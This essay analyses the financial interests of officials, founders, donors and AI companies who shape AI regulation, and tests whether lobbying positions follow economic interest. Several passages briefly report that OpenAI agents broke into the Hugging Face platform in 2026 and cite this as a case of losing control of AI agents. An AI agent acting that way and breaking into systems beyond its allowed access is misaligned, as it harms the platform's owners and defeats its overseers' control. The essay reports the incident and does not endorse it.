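Beard could look for all the delegates in the Treasury's records of the old debt, but no single set of records covers the people who draft AI rules. A researcher has to piece together each person's economic biography from half a dozen kinds of record, which governments created to deter corruption or protect investors. These records cover senior officials fairly well, but they are poor on the aides, academics, company staff and think-tank researchers who do much of the drafting.

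### The modern ledgers

| Record | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| US executive-branch disclosure forms | Senior officials' assets, debts and outside posts | Exact values, the contents of widely held funds, and the forms that many junior and temporary officials file in confidence |
| US ethics waivers | Why an official may work on matters that affect his or her own holdings | Often the size of each holding |
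| Congressional disclosures | Assets and trades of members and their better-paid aides | Exact values, and the assets of most junior aides |
| EU declarations of interests | Interests of each expert on the AI Act's scientific panel | Interests of outsiders who comment on drafts |
| Lobbying registers | Who paid for lobbying, roughly how much, and on which subjects | What the lobbyists asked for |
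| Grant databases and nonprofits' tax returns | Who received a grant, and how much | Usually the names of a charity's donors, and what those donors own |
| Stock-market filings | Exact shareholdings of directors, top executives and the largest owners | Everyone else's shares, and companies that have not listed |

US disclosure forms are the easiest to search. ProPublica's *Kevin Hassett* page, on one of President Trump's economic advisers, is part of a database of forms from Trump and 1,600 of his appointees. A researcher could use the database to look up every appointee who worked on an AI order. The values are vague, though. For example, Trump reported buying between $15,001 and $50,000 of shares in SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Trump's Financial Disclosure Reveals a Personal Stake in Musk's SpaceX (SPCX)*.

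Ethics waivers exist because US law makes it a crime for executive officials to work on particular matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a business partner, or an employer they are negotiating with for a job. The government can waive the ban if the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The law does not cover members of Congress, who may vote on bills that affect companies they own.

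In the US, a company's quarterly lobbying reports list what it spent and which bills it lobbied on. They don't show whether the company sent a congressional aide replacement text for a bill or only complained about it.

Nonprofits' tax returns appear a year or more late. Donor-advised funds make money harder to trace. The donor gives to a sponsoring charity and then recommends grants from the fund, so the recipient's records may name only the charity.

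Stock-market filings are the closest equivalent to the ledgers Beard used, because they list exactly how many shares named people own, but they can become public after a law has passed. The AI developer Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing to US regulators in June 2026, and the filing became public on 26 October. California and New York had already passed their frontier AI laws, so the public had no such record of what Anthropic's founders owned while legislators were debating the bills.

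Some interests do not appear in any of these records. People who leave an AI company may keep shares in it, and they need not disclose this to the public if they then advise a legislator while working at a think tank. A job that someone hopes to get also goes unrecorded until they accept it.

The six biographies that follow cover officials, company founders and advocates of both looser and stricter rules. They are not a fair sample, because most of the people in them became known through an accusation or a news investigation. Beard, by contrast, looked up every delegate, including those nobody had accused of anything.

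### David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. He was an unpaid "special government employee". Such employees may serve for only 130 days in any 365, and private firms may pay them while they serve. Senator Warren's office (2025) explained these rules when she and other lawmakers asked whether Sacks had exceeded the limit.

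Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, Fortune (2025) reported. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

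The White House gave him two ethics waivers in March 2025. The waivers described the financial interests he had kept as "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The White House did not post the AI waiver online until 13 June (Axios, 2025), so the public could not check it for about three months.

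In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped to shape, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The number of Sacks's holdings is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain from it. State rules for frontier models apply mainly to the largest developers, and he had sold his shares in several of those. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants would gain much more from the end of a state law on algorithmic discrimination. To estimate his interest, a researcher would have to check which state laws apply to each of the 400 companies.

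Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". His claim about the cost is plausible because special government employees, unlike most officials who have to sell assets, cannot defer the tax on their gains.

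Sacks now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, November 2026) reported that Craft's president and its chief operating officer were directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

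### Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it, so Hendrycks was much closer to the drafting than most advocates.

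He also held equity in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to make them safer. The company launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. The bill would have required independent audits, and opponents pointed out that a safety-testing company might gain customers from that requirement.

That same month, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and continue to advise the company without pay. He presented this as proof of his motives and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to follow his example. Gray Swan was a small private company, so the value of his stake at the time is unknown. It is also unclear how much the bill would have raised that value, since it did not require anyone to hire Gray Swan.

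He supported strict AI rules before the company existed, so the shares are unlikely to be the reason for his position. He probably thought AI was dangerous first and then helped start a company to make it safer.

### Cédric O

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In 2023 he became a founding adviser to Mistral, a French developer of AI models, and bought shares in it through his consultancy for €176.10. In December 2023, the month the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on the AI Act, the French magazine *Capital* estimated that the shares were worth about €23 million.

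In September 2023 the French prime minister also appointed him to a committee advising the government on generative AI. That autumn France opposed binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties would have applied directly to Mistral's business. O had already helped organise an open letter in which European executives criticised the Parliament's draft.

France's transparency authority had allowed O to open his consultancy on condition that he did not lobby certain former colleagues for three years. This did not stop the government from seeking his advice through a committee. He argued publicly that heavy rules would leave Europe dependent on American technology, a view he could have held without owning any shares.

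The price O paid is a poor measure of his financial interest, because founders and early advisers usually buy shares for almost nothing. The €23 million is an estimate based on what investors had paid for new shares in a funding round. Mistral was unlisted, so O could not simply have sold at that price. He owned the shares before the negotiations ended, which makes the order of events clearer than in many of Beard's cases.

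### Fei-Fei Li and the California experts

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Li was also the chief executive of World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. The company had announced $230 million of investment two weeks before the veto. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. Li had also published an article opposing the bill. The size of her stake in World Labs is not public.

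The group's report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency duties, whistleblower protection and third-party checks, though someone who knew only the facts above might have expected it to recommend leaving developers alone. California's frontier AI law, which followed that September, puts its main duties on developers far larger than World Labs. Li's company therefore had little to lose from the recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether she would have supported rules that were costly to it.

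In January 2026, after working on the report, Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. Nothing suggests that he expected this at the time of the report, but a declaration of interests made in 2025 could not have included it.

### Yoshua Bengio and the UN panel

The 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI advise governments but do not write binding rules. One of the panel's two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. LawZero's first donors, in 2025, included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of Anthropic's first investors.

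Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in Byline Times in September, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The headline indicates that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation. This acknowledgement does not establish that those interests altered anything the panel wrote.

Bengio is tied to Anthropic indirectly through Tallinn, who invested in the company and gave money to LawZero, which Bengio helps to lead. A rise in Anthropic's shares would make Tallinn richer and might let him give more, but LawZero would have no claim on the gain. Other members have more direct ties. Joelle Barral, for example, is a senior research director at Google's AI laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Google develops frontier models and is a large investor in Anthropic,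 so a rule that favoured either company could benefit her employer.

Researchers at Umeå University (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) had already objected in July that the panel's preliminary report did not settle how the panel secures or demonstrates its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations traces part of the problem to the panel's founding document. Governments set up the AI panel without agreeing how it would make rules on conflicts of interest, whereas the UN's climate panel has a plenary of member states that decides such rules.

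Some of the same critics faulted the panel's first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a technical failure of the models and neglected OpenAI's liability. That emphasis might suit OpenAI, but a warning that people could lose control of AI agents seems unlikely to help a company that sells them. Bengio had also been giving such warnings for years before the panel existed.

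### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic has seven founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Another founder, Jack Clark, has long represented the company in policy debates. According to Common Dreams, Clark and the chief executive of Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, are both members of the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed body separate from the scientific panel.

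Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the October 2026 filing showed each founder held about 240 million shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November, which made each founder's holding worth almost $20 billion. Nearly every frontier AI rule applies to the company, so no other drafters in these six cases have as much at stake.

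All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, but that the filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give the shares or to whom, and they cannot sell most of them for up to a year after the offering. In a January essay explaining his reasons, Dario Amodei had warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

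The founders' power over the company does not depend on how many shares they keep. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. The founders control the company that owns this share. Sataua (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to vote the special share.

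Anthropic calls the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust "financially disinterested", yet they can elect and remove a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A list of property like Beard's would record the founders' wealth but omit the trustees.

### Donors with AI holdings

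Many people who advise legislators on AI own no AI shares but are supported by grants from people who do. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the research on AI safety, including that of the Center for AI Safety. It has also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow may therefore draft questions for a hearing on AI while being supported by an investor in an AI company.

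Anthropic also pays for advocacy directly. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as Canelakes reported.

Investors who want lighter rules have spent heavily too. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Innovation Council Action, the group with two Craft executives as directors, promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, but Hashim found that the money never materialised.

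The investors' financial motive is easier to see. A venture capital firm that owns shares in hundreds of start-ups saves them money if it defeats a costly rule. A donor who owns Anthropic shares and pays for campaigns to regulate Anthropic may be acting against his own financial interest, or he may expect the rules to hurt its rivals more, and the grant records fit both explanations.

They also don't show how much freedom the recipients have. A research group that depends on one donor for most of its budget has reason to avoid offending that donor, even if the donor has never asked for anything. One could check whether grants continued after groups published conclusions their main funder disliked. This would be more informative than a diagram of who funds whom, but it requires knowing what the funder wanted.

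### Stakes that people have pledged, sold or placed in a fund

If a new rule raised Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent from $83, each founder's stake would gain about $200 million. Only about $40 million of that would come from the fifth of the stake that the founder has not pledged. A founder who cares only about personal wealth and intends to keep the pledge has reason to care about just the $40 million, but one who has plans for the pledged money, such as curing a disease, has reason to care about all $200 million.

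A pledge can also give other people an interest in the share price. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and about half its employees take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. The news site TechCrunch estimated the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Canelakes put their value at about $144 billion a few days later, after the price had fallen to $87.64. Any charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want the price to recover. If the recipients include research groups that advise on AI rules, those groups will have an interest in Anthropic's success that does not appear in any register of shareholders.

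Selling a stake removes the chance of future gain from it if the owner sells all of it before working on the rule. The owner still has the knowledge and friends he gained, which were central to Beard's thesis about group experience. Hendrycks knew as much about safety testing after giving up his Gray Swan shares as he did before. A sale can also leave related interests in place. Sacks sold his shares in xAI and Meta but kept his firm, whose value depends on how well the technology industry as a whole does.

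Fund stakes are the hardest to value. Suppose a venture fund owns 2 per cent of a company worth $10 billion, and one partner is entitled to a tenth of the fund's profits. The fund's stake is worth $200 million, so the partner's share is at most $20 million, and it could be nothing if the fund's other investments lose money. An outsider who knows only that the fund has a stake in the company can't tell where in that range the partner's share lies.

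Sacks's waivers depend on whether an interest is "substantial", but an interest can be large in dollars and small relative to its holder's wealth. One per cent of a billionaire's wealth is at least $10 million, which may be too little to change how the billionaire lives but is far more than most congressional aides will ever own. An aide with $40,000 of Nvidia shares could have a much smaller interest in dollars but a larger one relative to her wealth.

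Stakes like these are better reported as a range than as a single figure. An Anthropic founder's stake at the offering price would range from about $4 billion, counting only unpledged shares, to about $20 billion with pledged shares included. The same counting rule has to apply to both sides of a dispute. A researcher who counts the founders' pledged shares in full, but excludes a venture capitalist's fund stakes because their value is uncertain, will make supporters of regulation appear to hold more in AI shares than its opponents.

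## Do AI companies ask for the rules their interests predict?

Companies leave a better record of their positions than most individual drafters. They write to governors, testify before committees, sign open letters and pay for election campaigns. Several usually take a position on the same bill, which gives researchers the comparison group that Beard lacked. A company's interest also looks simpler than a person's, because its shareholders expect it to make money. This is only roughly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations, so their directors can legally weigh other aims against profit.

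### Why companies sometimes want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation, and that officials design it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give a company subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors, and control over substitutes and complements (goods that customers use instead of the company's product or together with it). For a company that sells access to its AI models, open-weight models are a substitute and chips are a complement. Stigler thought industries win these favours because each company has enough at stake to organise, while each consumer loses too little to do the same.

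One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farms used them and where the railroads mostly carried goods too far for trucks to compete. He compared these interests with the limits themselves and did not examine what the railroads had asked for.

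Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. If the start-up closes and the large developer can then raise its prices by 0.2 per cent without losing customers, it earns an extra $40 million, which is $20 million more than the audit costs.

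Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later companies may then copy that approach to avoid trouble, even if a different one would have been better. The argument is theoretical, and Callander offers no data on what AI companies have lobbied for.

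In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two sets of supporters. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' moral reasons for laws that also made money for the bootleggers. People now call any such alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". The two groups want the same law but different details. The Baptists, for example, would also have wanted the police to arrest bootleggers. The best place to look for a company's motives is therefore in the details of the rules it asks for.

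A developer also has reason to fear a regulator that it cannot control. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay about California's SB 1047 and similar bills, the policy writer Dean W. Ball expected AI to threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors and lawyers. He thought these groups would eventually press an AI regulator to obstruct whatever threatened them. If he is right, a company that helps to create a regulator may be helping those professions to obstruct AI.

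### Predictions for seven kinds of rule

The next table shows who gains and who loses from each rule. Many of the companies' positions are already known as of December 2026, so to limit hindsight, the predictions mechanically assume that companies support what raises their profits and oppose what lowers them. "Either" means that a rule costs a company money but may cost its rivals more or bring the company some other advantage.

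| Rule | Closed-model developers | Open-weight developers | Chip makers | Start-ups that use others' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws | Gain | Gain | Little effect | Gain |
| Transparency duties above a size threshold | Large ones lose slightly | Large ones lose slightly | Little effect | Exempt |
| Approval before release | Either | Lose | Lose if developers train fewer models | Lose if the rule covers adapted models |
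| Liability for harm | Lose | Lose most | Little effect | Gain if the developer pays |
| Limits on open-weight models | Gain | Lose | Lose some customers | Lose a cheap supply |
| Chip export controls | Gain | US ones gain, Chinese ones lose | Lose | Lose if they use Chinese models |
| Required wait between generations | Either | Either | Lose if training slows | Little effect |

The table has no column for investors because their interests follow from what they own. A venture capital firm that has invested in hundreds of start-ups shares the start-ups' interests. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but also rent computers to companies that run other developers' models, so they have interests on both sides of several of these rules.

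Open-weight developers do badly under approval and liability rules because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, or see what users do with it. Export controls help American developers by making it harder for Chinese competitors to train strong models, and may leave more chips for American buyers. Federal preemption saves money for any company that would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states, though the saving depends on how strict the federal rules are.

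The effects of a required wait are the hardest to work out. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and both must wait 75 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait delays each generation by 75 days for both companies, so the leader stays four months ahead. But if better models speed up research, the leader loses more, because the model it must wait to use is better. Competitors in countries without the rule do not wait. On the other hand, a slower race may require less spending on computing power, which would help every company in it. A company's interests could therefore predict either support or opposition, depending on which effect seems larger.

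Size thresholds exempt small competitors, so they should keep a large company from using regulation to raise those competitors' costs. The company could still use it to raise costs for other large developers with weaker safety practices. But by 2025 the main American developers had already published safety frameworks of some kind, so a duty to publish one would have cost them little.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on state laws

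OpenAI and Anthropic are about as similar as any two companies in the industry. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, both companies sell access to closed models, and they compete for many of the same customers and researchers. They belong in the same column of the table above. If a company's column explains what it asks for, the two should have asked for the same rules in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on SB 53, the transparency law for large frontier developers that California's governor signed in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed. OpenAI had written to him in August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI's letter fits the prediction that a large developer would mildly oppose such a law, and Anthropic's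 endorsement does not.

Their positions on New York's RAISE Act were closer. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised it as too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that made it more like California's law, and signed it in December. Both companies welcomed the result and said they still wanted a federal law. Both already had to comply with California's rules, so a similar law in New York added little to their costs.

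Preemption divided the companies more sharply. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times*. He has kept to that view. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive for Anthropic too, so its position is the opposite of what its economic interests would predict.

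Finer differences of interest could explain this. Anthropic promotes its reputation for safety, which may attract business customers and recruits, and supporting a cheap transparency law reinforces that reputation. OpenAI has far more consumers, including teenagers, so it has more to fear from state laws on chatbots. Both explanations are plausible, but they have the same weakness as Beard's account of George Mason, who owned so many kinds of property that some interest was bound to match his vote. The reputation theory would count as a prediction only if someone could use it to name, in advance, a safety law that Anthropic would oppose.

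Groups' positions on federal bills are harder to interpret when the bills combine preemption with safety duties. The preemption clause in the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan covered state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Groups representing the industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). An industry group may oppose such a bill because of the duties and a safety group because of the preemption, but a count of opponents would put them on the same side.

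### Open-weight models and chips

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models forced the industry to take sides within days. A ban would have removed a cheap substitute for closed models, so companies that sell closed models had an unusually clear interest in supporting it, and chip makers and start-ups had an equally clear interest in opposing it.

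On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison counted 235 corporate signers, including Nvidia and Amazon (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of every kind, so signing fits its interests. The reaction of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, also fits its interests. Its director, Harry Godfrey, said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

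The letter also contained a defence of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation lets developers imitate an expensive model cheaply, so the owners of expensive models have the most to lose from it. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed, though only after the letter had appeared and people had noticed their absence, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI had released some open-weight models in 2025, but it earned its money from closed ones, so its signature goes against the prediction. The delay suggests that it cared more about avoiding a reputation for hostility to open models than about the ban itself. Protecting its reputation is also an interest, but a table of costs would not include it.

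Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. In response to the charge that Anthropic wanted to protect its business, he argued that a ban would not address his main worry, which is that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights.

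In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amodei asked instead for chip export controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models. Masnick objected that these measures would ban everything that makes open models good, and pointed out that Anthropic had never released one. He has a point about distillation, where Anthropic's request matches its commercial interest exactly. Testing is harder to judge. A test that every model must pass could be a serious obstacle for open-weight developers, because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards. But someone worried about misuse would give the same reason for wanting the test.

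Companies' positions match their interests most closely on export controls. Tighter controls would deny chips to Anthropic's foreign competitors, and Amodei wants them tightened. He supports three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Nvidia, which would lose sales, wants looser controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the existing ones a failure in 2025. Amodei says he has held his view for many years, and it is also common among officials who own no AI shares, so the match does not establish that Anthropic's profits are the reason for it.

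### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money is better evidence of what a company or investor wants than a signed letter, because signing takes almost no effort, while the donor could have spent the money on something else. Much of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a network that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, campaigns for a single national framework in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, backed Bores. Meta set up its own committees, some for races in the state legislatures that write these laws.

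Andreessen Horowitz's spending fits its interests. Anthropic's spending, like that of the donors who own its shares, may or may not fit theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar products and costs, yet money from OpenAI's Brockman and from Anthropic went to opposite sides of the same race.

The spending does not appear to have achieved much. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that the committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did the committees' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious reason to read the results that way. Democrats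 won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

### The pacing plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments, he proposed, should seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

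OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also noted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An industry that asks the government for permission to compete less hard is doing what Stigler expected industries to do. But a person who sincerely wanted competitors to slow down would have to ask for the same permission and reassure them that they would not lose by slowing down.

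Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, and his main complaint was about letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation but did not want to let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

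Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's position on rules has followed its place in the race, and OpenAI's record does not fit the idea that leaders ask for rules to protect their lead. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models during the early debate, when it was well ahead. In 2025, when it still had more customers and revenue than Anthropic, it asked for relief from state rules. By September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game, and OpenAI favoured pacing. OpenAI has therefore supported strict rules both as the leader and as the challenger, and resisted mild ones as the leader. Anthropic supported safety rules both when it was behind and when it was ahead.

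The Hugging Face break-in is a better explanation for OpenAI's change. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had felt it "viscerally", unlike earlier security breaches, and that OpenAI had paused its own training because of it. He then said in July, weeks before Amodei's essay, that the industry might have to pace development. The break-in could have changed Altman's mind about the danger. It also changed OpenAI's interests, because a company that has just had a public accident may prefer shared rules to being singled out.

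### The November proposals and the charge of capture

The companies went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, but called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

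Brockman's signature is striking because he had helped to start Leading the Future the year before. The two choices are not strictly incompatible, since he might want one federal law that lets states regulate less and another that limits superintelligence. But he held the same job at OpenAI when he made both choices, so if he did move toward stricter rules, his financial interest in the company is unlikely to be the whole reason.

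David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen reported his argument that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This argument about raising rivals' costs would be a strong objection to a law that imposed the same audits on everyone.

Whether Sacks's objection applies to Amodei's plan depends on who would have to comply. Amodei was writing about frontier developers, and most businesses that adapt a small model for their own use are far from the frontier. A bill with a clear size or capability threshold would meet most of the objection. VandeHei and Allen instead answer that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter. But this answer defends wider coverage, which makes Sacks's point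 about costs more relevant.

Sacks identified companies that might benefit from the plan, but he also did not try to show that it departs from the public interest, as the narrow definition of capture requires. The same method would count against him, because his remaining investments could gain from lighter rules. If a possible benefit is enough to dismiss an argument, both men's arguments fail, and we learn nothing about the plan.

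Yandle's distinction provides a better test, because it lets us compare Amodei's plan with what the likely Baptists want. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders in September with more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave stronger state laws in place. Some safety groups depend on donors who own AI shares, so they are not perfect Baptists, but consumer groups have little to gain from protecting Anthropic.

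A bootlegger in Anthropic's position would probably support the audits but ask for something in return, such as preemption or a shield against lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. According to Mowshowitz, he wants to keep existing tort liability, so that a developer that fails to take reasonable care has to pay for the harm even if it followed the regulations. This is considerable evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. However, he stopped short of the broader liability in the SAFE AI draft, and his fault-based rule would cost a careful developer less.

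The three bills before Congress also differ in their details. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, since it contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer that wanted to keep its costs down should prefer it, while one that wanted to keep competitors out might prefer the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Amodei's principles most resemble the SAFE AI Act, which provides for evaluators inside companies and is the only one of the three that would let officials limit the growth of capabilities. However, the SAFE AI evaluators would be government staff, whereas Anthropic's first step was to admit evaluators from outside organisations under terms it had agreed with them. Agreeing with principles also commits a company to little until a bill contains dates, fines and definitions.

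Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reported that Anthropic had on its own adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days, on everyone. A company that puts profit first would accept a longer wait only if its rivals had to wait too, but so would a company that puts safety first if it thought that falling behind would leave the field to less careful developers. The six-week delay may have set Anthropic back more, but an outsider can't tell whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway.

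Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the plan, replied that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not. Testing the claim would require a list of all the decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those in which Anthropic chose revenue, and only Anthropic could compile it.

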